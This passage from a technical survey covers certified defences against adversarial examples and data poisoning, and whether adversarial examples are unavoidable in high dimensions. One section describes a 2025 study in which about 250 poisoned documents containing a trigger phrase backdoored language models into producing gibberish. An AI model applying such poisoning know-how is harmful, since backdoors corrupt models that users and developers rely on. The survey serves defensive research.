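The theorem holds for every base classifier, but it is useless for one that fails on noisy images, as ordinary networks do, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. Salman and colleagues trained on adversarial examples aimed at the vote, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

The current approach is to remove the noise before classifying, with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images by removing a little at a time). The proof still holds because the denoiser becomes part of the base classifier. This makes it possible to use a strong existing network trained on clean images. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the denoiser's estimate of the noise is slightly wrong, so it produces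 images unlike any in the classifier's training data. They search for noise that leads to the denoised images the classifier finds hardest, and train the classifier on those.

The table gives certified robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at several l2 radii. Where the second column shows a range, different models produced the results at different radii.

| Method | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
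|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 44–67 | 49 | 37 | – | 19 | 12 |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 | – |
| Diffusion denoiser, σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | – |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 68–79 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6% at radius 0.25 and 46.6% at radius 1, with 75.2% accuracy on unaltered images. These figures come from only 100 test images, so each could easily be off by five points. Even so, the result at radius 1 is far above the 22.4% that the Lipschitz network LipNeXt certified at that radius.

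The two denoiser rows show the main trade-off. Low noise keeps the network accurate but limits the radius, and the entry at radius 2.0 is zero because the radius cannot exceed 3.2σ. High noise raises this limit but reduces accuracy below it. Sun and colleagues try to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. An attacker could then target the choice of σ, so they make that choice with a second smoothed classifier and certify it too. The certified radius for the image is the smaller of the two radii.

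Their method beats an earlier one of its kind at most radii, but the table doesn't support their claim to have overcome the limit of a single noise level. On ImageNet, plain denoising is more accurate than their method at every radius up to 1.5 with σ = 0.5, and at 2.0 with σ = 1. Their method does, however, give a single classifier with some certified accuracy at all of these radii. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) states that smoothing still certifies robustness only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate images.

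### Small changes to every pixel

Randomized smoothing does much worse against l-infinity attacks, where the attacker can change every pixel a little. If an image has d colour values and each can change by e, the total change can have an l2 length of e√d, so an l2 radius must be divided by √d to give an l-infinity radius. The radius of 0.64 covers a change of 3 grey levels out of 255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 image, but less than half a grey level in a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. To certify the usual 8 levels on such a photograph with a 90% vote, σ would have to be 9.5, which is more than nine times the range from black to white.

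Other kinds of noise don't help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels and symmetric around zero. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent errors partly cancel, so the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who shifts every pixel by e moves the sum by e × d, with no cancellation. The vote flips once e × d is comparable with σ√d, so the radius is at most a constant times σ/√d. For a vote of 90% to 10%, the constant in their general bound is 2.24, compared with 1.28 for normal noise, so no noise of this kind can certify twice the radius that normal noise does. Noise spread evenly over a cube does worse, with a radius that shrinks like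 1/d.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the guarantee is to hold for every base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d for 99% of the pixels. This is true of any noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels. The permitted changes form a cube with half-width e, whose corners are at distance e√d from the centre. At least d/2 of the directions to the corners are at right angles to one another, and to hide a move in each of them, the noise has to be spread widely in all of them at once. Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually swamp the useful information in the image.

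That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. Suppose we enlarge a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 by repeating every pixel 16 times. Averaging each block of 16 cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ can be four times as large without losing information. The l2 radius then quadruples, which offsets the fourfold growth of √d, so the l-infinity radius stays the same. Cohen and colleagues similarly note, for l2 certificates, that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. Real photographs also gain fine detail with resolution, which heavy noise would destroy, but most of what identifies an object is spread over many pixels.

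The constant matters too. For a perturbation of 8 grey levels on a 224 × 224 photograph and a vote of 90% to 10%, the explicit bound in Blum and colleagues' proof requires an average noise level of only 0.24, which current base classifiers handle easily. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correlated noise at that image size. For independent noise, Kumar and colleagues' bound requires a level of at least 5.4, which is far too much for a classifier unless the picture is extremely redundant.

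Both results also concern what one can prove from the votes alone, assuming the worst base classifier consistent with them. A network that recognizes cats does not simply sum pixels, so its smoothed version may resist much larger l-infinity changes than the certificate covers. A proof that used the network's structure might show this.

### Averaging over training sets

Averaging can also make a classifier stable to changes in its training data. Bagging draws many random parts of the training set, called bags, trains a model on each and averages the models' scores. Jake Soloff, Rina Foygel Barber and Rebecca Willett proved in 2024 that this makes any learning rule with bounded scores stable, even without the convex loss and fixed penalty that make a support vector machine stable.

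A simple version shows why. Let a coin toss decide whether each training example goes into a bag, and let the scores lie between 0 and 1. From bag to bag, the score at a given input varies, with a variance of at most 1/4. Since the coin tosses are independent, the parts of this variance that the individual examples account for add up to no more than the total. The part belonging to one example works out to be exactly the square of the amount by which deleting that example would change the average score. So

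sum over all examples of (change in score on deletion)² ≤ 1/4.

At most 100 examples can therefore change the score by 0.05 or more each, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. (This holds for the average over all possible bags. With a finite number of bags, chance adds some error.)

The bound applies to typical examples rather than the exceptional ones an attacker looks for. Suppose a rule outputs 1 if one particular example is in its bag and 0 otherwise. The average score is 0.5, and deleting that example lowers it to 0. Bagging with large bags therefore gives no useful value for K, the largest shift that changing a single example can cause.

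Averaging makes a classifier stable when each model is trained on a small bag of examples. If each example is in only one bag out of a thousand, replacing it can change the average by at most 0.001, because the other bags stay the same. Jia, Cao and Gong used this in 2021 to certify that 91.1% of MNIST test images would be classified correctly whichever 100 training examples an attacker changed. But models trained on tiny bags are accurate only on easy tasks, and recognising handwritten digits is one of the easiest.

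### Returning more than one label

Even when the scores are stable, a small change in them can change the label near a tie. In *Building a Stable Classifier with the Inflated Argmax* (2024), Soloff, Barber and Willett therefore let the classifier return a set of labels when the scores are close. For a chosen tolerance ε, a label belongs to the set if moving the list of scores by an l2 distance of less than ε could put that label's score at least ε/√2 above every other score.

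With two classes and ε = 0.1, the classifier returns both labels when the scores are less than 0.071 apart. Scores of 0.52 and 0.48 give both labels, while 0.55 and 0.45 give only the first. Changing the output from only the first label to only the second means changing the gap from 0.071 to −0.071, which requires moving the scores by at least 0.1. Soloff and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, two lists of scores less than ε apart always give at least one label in common.

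Combined with bagging, this gives a guarantee about labels that requires no assumptions about the learner. With ten classes, scores that add up to 1, coin-toss bags and ε = 0.1, there are at most 90 training examples whose deletion could produce a set with no label in common with the original one. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes answers "3 or 8", which is acceptable if a person reviews the doubtful cases, but less so if a machine has to act on the answer. The guarantee also has the same weakness as bagging, because an attacker can target one of those 90 examples.

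### Voting over flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) treats smoothing as an operation on any function, including the whole procedure that takes a training set and a test input and returns a label. Adding noise to the training set then protects against poisoning. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, explains the version for attackers who flip training labels between two classes. The defender flips each label with probability q, trains a classifier on the result, repeats this many times, and takes a vote among the classifiers.

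Suppose q is 0.4. A label of 1 stays 1 with probability 0.6. If an attacker has already flipped it to 0, it ends up as 1 with probability 0.4. One flip by the attacker therefore changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and b flips change it by a factor of at most 1.5^b. If the losing label gets 1% of the votes, nine flips can raise its share to at most 38%, so the majority stands, but ten might overturn it.

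Training a network thousands of times for every test input would take far too much computation. Rosenfeld describes a method in which the defender converts each image into a list of features, using a network trained on other data or without labels, and fits only a linear classifier to the labels by least squares. The prediction for a test image is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the images, so computing the prediction for a new set of flipped labels takes one multiplication and one addition per label.

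A weighted sum of independent random labels also makes sampling unnecessary, because the Chernoff bound limits the probability that the sum lands on the wrong side. This removes sampling error and can make the certificate much larger. A unanimous sample of 100,000 rounds can establish only that the losing label's probability is below about 0.00007, which covers 21 flips at q = 0.4. If the Chernoff bound puts that probability below 10⁻⁵⁰, the same calculation covers 282 flips.

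On MNIST images of 1s and 7s, this method certified 75% accuracy with 4% of the training labels (about 520) flipped. With that many flips, an undefended network did worse than guessing. The method relies on features that the attacker can't influence, so it doesn't protect against altered images. A larger q makes certified accuracy decline more slowly as more labels are flipped, but it lowers accuracy when there is no attack, much as a larger σ does for noisy images.

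### Differential privacy

The factor of 1.5 is a guarantee of differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomized learning rule is differentially private with parameter ε if changing one training example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, though a common variant also allows a small additional probability. Flipping labels with q = 0.4 gives ε = 0.41 for changes to labels. Because a single record has little influence on the result, the result reveals little about that record, and an attacker who controls the record can do little to change the result.

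Differential privacy is therefore a stability bound like K, except that it limits probabilities instead of scores. Suppose ε is 0.1, there are two classes, and the rule returns A with probability 0.9. Changing 16 training examples can raise the probability of B to at most 0.1 × e^1.6, just under one half, so A remains more likely. Privately trained deep networks often have an ε of 1 or more, and the same calculation then guarantees that A remains more likely after at most one change.

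The bound also applies only to the random training procedure. A network trained once is a single draw from that procedure, and the privacy guarantee doesn't ensure that its label would have been the same with slightly different training data. Certifying a label requires a vote over many training runs. According to Cohen and colleagues, the first certificates for randomized smoothing also came from the mathematics of differential privacy, applied to changes in an image's pixels instead of changes in people's records.

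### One model for each part of the data

In 2021, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a defence that needs no noise. It splits the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a vote among their predictions. Each example is in only one part, so inserting or deleting an example can change only one vote, whatever the example contains.

Suppose 60 models vote for A and 30 for B. Each vote that an attacker turns from A to B narrows the lead of 30 by two. After 14 changes A still wins, 46 to 44, and a fifteenth ties the vote. The vote thus tolerates 14 inserted or deleted examples, or 15 if ties go to A. Replacing one example with another may change two votes. Levine and Feizi assign examples to parts by a fixed calculation on their content, so the old example may leave one part while the new one enters another. In that case, the certificate covers seven replacements.

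Splitting the training data into more parts gives an attacker more votes to overturn, but leaves each model less data to learn from. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, and against nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

They did much better against attackers who change only labels. Because the images can then be trusted, each model can learn from all of them without labels and use only the labels in its own part. This version certified at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images against more than 300 flipped labels. By comparison, in the *Datamodels* experiments, changing 35 well-chosen labels per test image was enough to flip half of an undefended network's predictions.

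These results are from 2021, and newer work has also tried to avoid voting. Sosnin and colleagues' 2025 method follows a single training run and tracks a range for each weight that contains every value the weight could take if the data were poisoned. The ranges widen with every training step, so the method still can't handle long training runs of large networks.

### What attackers need

A result from October 2025 suggests how many poisoned documents a certificate for a language model would have to cover. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in documents that began normally, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish. About 250 of these documents made models of every size produce gibberish whenever the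 trigger appeared, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack didn't work reliably. Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, and the researchers didn't establish whether the same pattern holds for more dangerous behaviour or larger models.

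An attack that needs a fixed number of documents gets easier as training sets grow, because there are more opportunities to insert them. A defence that tolerates a fixed share of the data also benefits, because that share comes to more documents. The 4% tolerated in Rosenfeld's digit experiment is about 25,000 times the share used in the attack on the largest language model. But that experiment involved telling apart only two digits, with trustworthy images and wrong labels, and its result doesn't carry over to documents that an attacker writes from scratch.

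Levine and Feizi's vote would apply in principle, with each model voting on the next word, but the models would be too small to be an acceptable replacement for a large one. The winning word needs a lead of more than 500 votes to guarantee that 250 poisoned documents can't change the result. That requires at least 501 models, and with exactly 501 they must all agree. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Split 501 ways, that text would give each model about 520 million tokens, which in the same proportion would suit a model with 26 million parameters.

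The certificate is probably far too pessimistic here, because it is calculated as if one bad document in a model's part of the training data were enough to corrupt that model. If the 2025 finding also held for models this small, which nobody has tested, corrupting each model would take about 250 bad documents in its part. Changing 251 of the 501 votes would then take more than 60,000.

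## Do adversarial examples become unavoidable in high dimensions?

Adversarial examples are unavoidable for some kinds of high-dimensional data, but probably not for natural images. If the data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and a classifier misclassifies even one point in a thousand, nearly every point lies close to a misclassified one. Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so robust classifiers could exist for them, though ordinary training doesn't produce them.

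### Many small changes add up

A linear score has the same slope everywhere, so it is about as smooth as a function can be, yet an attacker can move it a long way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Suppose the score has n weights of average size w, and an attacker shifts every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the score. The score then rises by ε × w × n. With weights of 0.05, shifts of 0.03 moved the score of a 784-pixel digit by about 1.2. The same weights and shifts would move the score of a 224 × 224 photograph, which has 150,528 colour values, by about 226.

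Limiting the l2 Lipschitz constant slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If every weight is plus or minus 1/√n, the constant is 1, and the same attack moves the score by 0.03 × √n. That is 0.84 for the digit and 11.6 for the photograph.

More dimensions help the attacker only if the margins grow more slowly than the attack. Suppose every coordinate averages 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and all the weights are positive. With n coordinates and an average weight of w, the typical score has size 0.1 × w × n. An attacker limited to 0.03 per coordinate can shift it by at most 0.03 × w × n, which is too little at any n. The attacker benefits when the score depends on many coordinates that do little to separate the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25. People could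 still read the digits, and the pattern of changes looked nothing like a 3 or a 7.

### Random networks are almost linear

The sign of a linear score with random weights is easy to flip in high dimensions. At an input x with d coordinates, most of the terms cancel, so the size of the score is typically about ‖w‖ × ‖x‖/√d, where w is now the whole list of weights. Moving x by a distance r in the steepest direction changes the score by ‖w‖ × r, so a step of about ‖x‖/√d is usually enough to change the sign. With 3,072 coordinates, that is 1.8% of the length of x.

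Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that ReLU networks with random weights behave in much the same way. For any fixed input x, a single gradient step of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d very probably flips the sign of the output. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes between x and the decision boundary. A ReLU unit that switches on or off changes the gradient abruptly, but in a wide network a small step has little effect on the total gradient. This kind of smoothness makes the attack easier, because the gradient at x accurately predicts how the output changes all the way to the boundary.

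The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem covers only networks of fixed depth. Bartlett and colleagues also show that if the depth grows fast enough with the dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, so it has no adversarial examples but also can't classify anything.

The results for random networks left open whether trained networks stay almost linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that lines from an image towards an adversarial example cross more of a trained network's linear pieces than lines in random directions. The paper overstates this finding as a refutation of the linear explanation, since the number of pieces doesn't show how much the slope changes between them. The measurements rule out exact linearity around an image, but the argument for random networks needs only approximate linearity.

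*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to random convolutional networks of any width and any fixed depth. Its proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how small the neighbourhood of a set can be. Similar inequalities also apply to the data, whatever the classifier.

### Almost every point is close to an error

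On a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√d. For d = 3,072 that is 0.018. Almost the whole surface therefore lies in a narrow band around the equator, whichever direction we call north, and so almost every point is close to the southern half. The same holds for any other set that covers at least half of the sphere, because a half-sphere has the smallest neighbourhood of all such sets. This effect is called concentration of measure. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses the bound that the share of the sphere further than r from such a set is at most 0.63 × exp(−(d − 1)r²/2).

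Suppose now that a classifier mislabels a share m of the sphere, and let r = √(2 ln(1/m)/d). At this distance the bound is just below m. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply the bound twice:

1. The points within r of an error cover at least half of the sphere. If they didn't, the remaining points would cover more than half, and the share of the sphere further than r from them would be less than m. The errors fill a share m, so some error would lie within r of a remaining point, which is impossible.
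2. Because the points within r of an error cover at least half of the sphere, all but a share m of the sphere lies within r of one of them, and therefore within 2r of an error.

Nearly every point is therefore within 2 × √(2 ln(1/m)/d) of an error. For m = 0.001 and d = 3,072, this distance is 0.13, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

| Share of errors | Distance, d = 3,072 | Distance, d = 150,528 |
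|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.110 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.134 | 0.019 |
| 1 in a million | 0.190 | 0.027 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.268 | 0.038 |

Reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a trillion only doubles the distance. Rearranging the errors doesn't help much either. The best arrangement for the classifier puts them all in one round cap, but at an error rate of one in a thousand, 99.9% of the points are still within 0.11 of that cap.

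*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point came from made no mistakes on 20 million new points. An attack that moved points only along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For an error rate of one in ten million, the largest possible average distance to the nearest error is about 0.23, so the network was not unusually fragile for its accuracy.

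### A smooth score is nearly constant

Concentration also limits how much a smooth score can vary over most of the sphere. Suppose a score on the sphere has Lipschitz constant 1 and median M. The points that score M or less cover at least half of the sphere, so almost every point is within a short distance r of one of them and scores at most M + r. The same argument, applied to the points that score M or more, shows that almost every point scores at least M − r. For d = 3,072 and r = 0.07, the score is within 0.07 of its median on more than 99.9% of the sphere, even though it may differ by 2 between opposite poles.

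If the classifier gives each of two labels to half of the sphere, we can take the median score to be zero. Then 99.9% of the points have a margin and a certificate of at most 0.07. A Hölder condition with C = 1 and exponent 1/2 lets the score vary by up to √0.07, or 0.26, but the certificate is then the square of the score, so it is still at most 0.07.

This limit does not apply to the concentric spheres because each class has its own sphere. The score ‖x‖ − 1.15 has Lipschitz constant 1 and is constant on each sphere, at −0.15 on the inner one and 0.15 on the outer one. It makes no errors and certifies a radius of 0.15 at every point, in any number of dimensions. The theorem about errors assumes that errors exist, so it does not apply to such a classifier.

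This score is harder to learn than to write down. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned to separate the spheres perfectly. With a million examples, it got well over half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes wrong and had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. Nearest-neighbour classification does worse, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out. Two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, but a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from a random point on the inner one, so its nearest training example usually has the wrong label. The paper describes a method that uses the distances between all the training points to produce a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

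### Theorems that need no errors

Other theorems apply even to a classifier that makes no mistakes. Shafahi and colleagues consider images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, compared with an even spread over the cube. The share of its images that the classifier mislabels, or that lie within l2 distance ε of a different label, is at least

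1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and all but 0.03% of its images are within distance 1 of an image with another label. By comparison, the diagonal of the cube is 55 for images with 3,072 values.

The guarantee depends entirely on the assumption about U. Suppose the images of a class leave 0.7% of each value's range unused. The remaining cube has 0.993³⁰⁷² of the full volume, or about 4 parts in ten billion, so U is above two billion. For ε = 1.74, the l2 length of changing every value by 8 grey levels, the formula then gives a negative number and so guarantees nothing.

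The theorem is also weak for l-infinity changes. A classifier that only tests whether the first pixel is above 0.5 splits the cube in half, and a change of 8 grey levels can flip its label for only 6% of the cube. The guarantee is strong when an attacker may change a few values completely. For an evenly spread class, changing 150 of the 3,072 values is enough to flip the label of more than 99% of images.

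*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the even spread with a generator, a function that turns d random numbers from a normal distribution into an image. If the generator has Lipschitz constant L and no label covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier, over 80% of images are within 2L of an image with a different label. The typical image has length at least √(d − 1) in suitable units. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 2% of that length for d = 10,000 but 46% for d = 20. The dimension d is the number of independent ways images vary, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

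The theorem also explains why one altered image can fool several classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of images, at least 79% of images have a change no longer than 2L that flips both labels.

Both theorems count every change of label, including correct ones, as when a short step turns a real "3" into a real "8". Fawzi and colleagues accept that their argument also applies to people. They conclude that if human vision resists small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

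### Poisoning by the same argument

Mahloujifar and colleagues apply concentration to training sets as well. They treat a training set of n independently drawn examples as a point in a space with one coordinate per example, where the distance between two sets is the number of examples that differ. If a learning rule produces a given bad outcome, such as a wrong label for one particular test image, on a small share of random training sets, concentration implies that almost any training set can be made to produce it by replacing a number of examples proportional to √n. Every example in the altered set has its correct label, so checking labels wouldn't expose the attack.

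If 1% of clean training sets of 50,000 examples produce some outcome, the standard bound for such spaces implies that an attacker can produce it from 99% of training sets by replacing about 680 examples, or 1.4% of the data. The attacker has to know the whole training set and find the right replacements. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that, for the corresponding attacks on inputs, an attacker can often do this search in a reasonable time.

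A stable learning rule is consistent with this theorem because it makes bad outcomes rare. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and 50,000 training examples, replacing one example changes a penalized kernel classifier's score by at most 0.002. If an input's score averages 1 over random training sets, then by the same mathematics it is negative for at most 0.005% of those sets.

### Real data do not fill the space

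Concentration theorems assume that the data are spread widely, and natural images are not. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that whether a robust classifier can exist depends on how widely the data are spread. Suppose the data lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and some classifier is robust to changes of length ε on all but a share δ of the data. Then at least one class must have all but a share δ of its data in a set that fills at most exp(−nε) of the region the classifier assigns to that class. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1 part in 10¹³³. This is less extreme than it sounds, because in 3,072 dimensions, shrinking a ball's radius by a tenth reduces its volume by an even larger factor.

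A small volume isn't enough for robustness if all the classes occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also prove a converse, that a robust classifier exists if each class has its own set and the sets barely overlap after being enlarged by 2ε. In their example on the sphere, class 1 lies within 0.1 of a pole and gets denser towards it, while class 2 is spread evenly over the rest.

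High dimension helps the defender in this example. If the boundary is 0.8 from the pole, no change shorter than 0.7 can flip the label of any point in class 1. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of class 2 is close to the equator, which is 1.57 from the pole, and all but about 0.004% of it is more than 0.7 from the boundary. If the data were spread evenly in the same number of dimensions, nearly every certificate would be at most 0.07.

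These proofs show that a robust classifier exists, but generally not how to find it. Pal and colleagues build one for data near a few low-dimensional flat surfaces, one per class. On MNIST, they can certify its robustness to some input changes that randomized smoothing can't.

Measurements suggest that classifiers for real images can be robust. The measured distances between classes are larger than the perturbations in the usual attacks. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contains 1% of the images, and the images' average l2 distance to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. So no theorem that uses only the error rate and the geometry of MNIST could explain the network's fragility. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several methods for estimating how concentrated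 a dataset is, and therefore how robust any classifier for it could be.

The number of pixels alone also matters less than it seems. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that the l2 change needed to fool every possible classifier grows in proportion to the image's width. The l2 length of the image grows at the same rate, so the change stays the same size relative to the image. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained ones followed the theorem. Digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs, yet networks for the photographs were far more vulnerable, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the photographs' greater variety. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer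 depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

### The regions that networks label with confidence

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that trained networks are confident even far from natural images, although a classifier could be unsure there if natural images occupy so little of the space. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with images of pure noise and repeatedly changed them to raise the network's confidence until it passed 90%. They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary substantially.

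For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this number was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For the natural images of a class, it was about 10, or 20 by a second method. For the image model CLIP, it was more than 135,000 out of 150,528 for "a photo of a bedroom", and about the same for a string of random letters. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and these sets were further from random noise images. Even in the most robust networks, the sets had about 250 dimensions. In those networks, a few of the samples for the lowest-dimensional classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while nearly all other samples looked like noise.

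Salvatore and colleagues infer that the high dimension causes adversarial examples, since a set that nearly fills the space is close to every image. The evidence for causation is weaker than the evidence for a correlation. Their samples start as noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions, and stop changing as soon as the network is confident. If the confident region is close to the starting points, the samples keep almost all of that variation. The high measured dimension therefore partly reflects how small a change makes the network confident, which is the fragility it is meant to explain. The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares every image that a network accepts with only the photographs that happen to occur. People also recognize a cat in a grainy photograph, and grain can vary in every pixel.

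The findings are still compatible with those of Pal and colleagues. If the images of each class vary in only 10 or 20 main directions, the data may well be concentrated enough for a robust classifier to exist. The ordinary networks that Salvatore and colleagues measured do not exploit this concentration, and the most robust ones exploit it only partly.

### Why random noise misses adversarial examples

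A network can classify an input correctly under thousands of samples of random noise and still have an adversarial example very close to that input. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi and Fawzi, 2015) gave an early theoretical explanation. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular direction, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary, so random noise moves the input very little towards the boundary.

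Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how unlikely noise is to find the boundary. Suppose a flat boundary passes an input at distance ε, and we draw random points from a ball of radius δ around the input, with δ larger than ε. Each point lands across the boundary with a probability of at most

½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

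where n is the number of dimensions. They also tested networks that separate two CIFAR-10 classes, on images for which they had already found an adversarial change. They gave each image 2,000 random changes at every noise radius:

| Noise radius, compared with the adversarial change | Largest chance per try, flat boundary | Images mislabelled at least once in 2,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10⁻¹⁹² | 0.17% |
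| 5 times | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 2.57% |
| 10 times | 10⁻⁷ | 40.57% |

The measured rates are low for such large changes, but far higher than a flat boundary at the distance the attack found would allow. With a flat boundary, 2,000 tries at ten times the adversarial change should have mislabelled at most 0.02% of the images. The rates may be higher because real boundaries curve around an image, or because the attack missed a closer point on the boundary. If the true distance were half what the attack found, the chance per try at the largest radius could be as high as 1%. On ImageNet, where attacks succeeded on over 94% of images, noise ten times the size of the adversarial change fooled two standard networks on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable images.

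Errors under large random noise do, however, imply errors under small deliberate changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) shows this with an isoperimetric inequality for normal noise. If a network mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image at a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of all the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error, while the noise itself has a length of about 5.5.

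Training on random noise is a poor defence because random noise is unlikely to find adversarial examples, which also makes it a poor test. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary MNIST network mislabelled 89.4% of adversarial examples. The error rate was 86.2% or 90.4% after training with random noise of the same size per pixel, depending on the kind of noise, and 17.9% after adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with noise on CIFAR-10 brought little benefit and greatly reduced accuracy. They also criticise methods that use noise to certify robustness, because finding an error by chance could take exponentially many tries. That objection doesn't apply to randomized smoothing, which certifies the base classifier's majority vote under noise and doesn't need to find that classifier's adversarial examples.

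### The option not to answer

Most of these theorems assume that the classifier has to label every input. A classifier that can abstain may leave the empty parts of the space unlabelled. If its score has Lipschitz constant L, a simple rule is to abstain whenever the score has absolute value at most L × ε. Changing an input by less than ε can then make the classifier abstain, but it can't turn one label into the other. This rule is useless when the data are spread evenly over the sphere, because with 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.07, a score whose median is zero would make the classifier abstain on 99.9% of it.

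Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*, ask whether abstaining can also help a network with no useful Lipschitz constant. They assume that a tiny change to an image can move its features (the numbers in the network's last layer) any distance, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace, such as a line. If the classifier must always answer, the attacker has a significant chance of success against at least one class, however far apart the classes are. For instance, almost every line eventually crosses a flat boundary between two classes.

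Their defence gives an input the label of its nearest training example in feature space, but abstains if that example is beyond a set distance. The attacker can succeed only if their line passes within that distance of an example of another class. High dimension makes this harder, because a random line almost always misses any particular example. Suppose there are 100 features, the set distance is 1 and every example of another class is at least 2 away. A random line then passes within 1 of any given example with a probability of at most 2⁻⁹⁹, so even with 50,000 examples the attacker's chance is below 10⁻²⁵.

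The randomness of the line is a strong assumption. A real attacker searches for changes that move the features towards another class, and the available directions may not be random. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is an abstraction, but they extend the guarantee to directions that are only partly random. In experiments with this kind of attacker, their method reached high robust accuracy and rarely abstained. They trained with contrastive learning, which pulls the features of similar images together and pushes those of different images apart.

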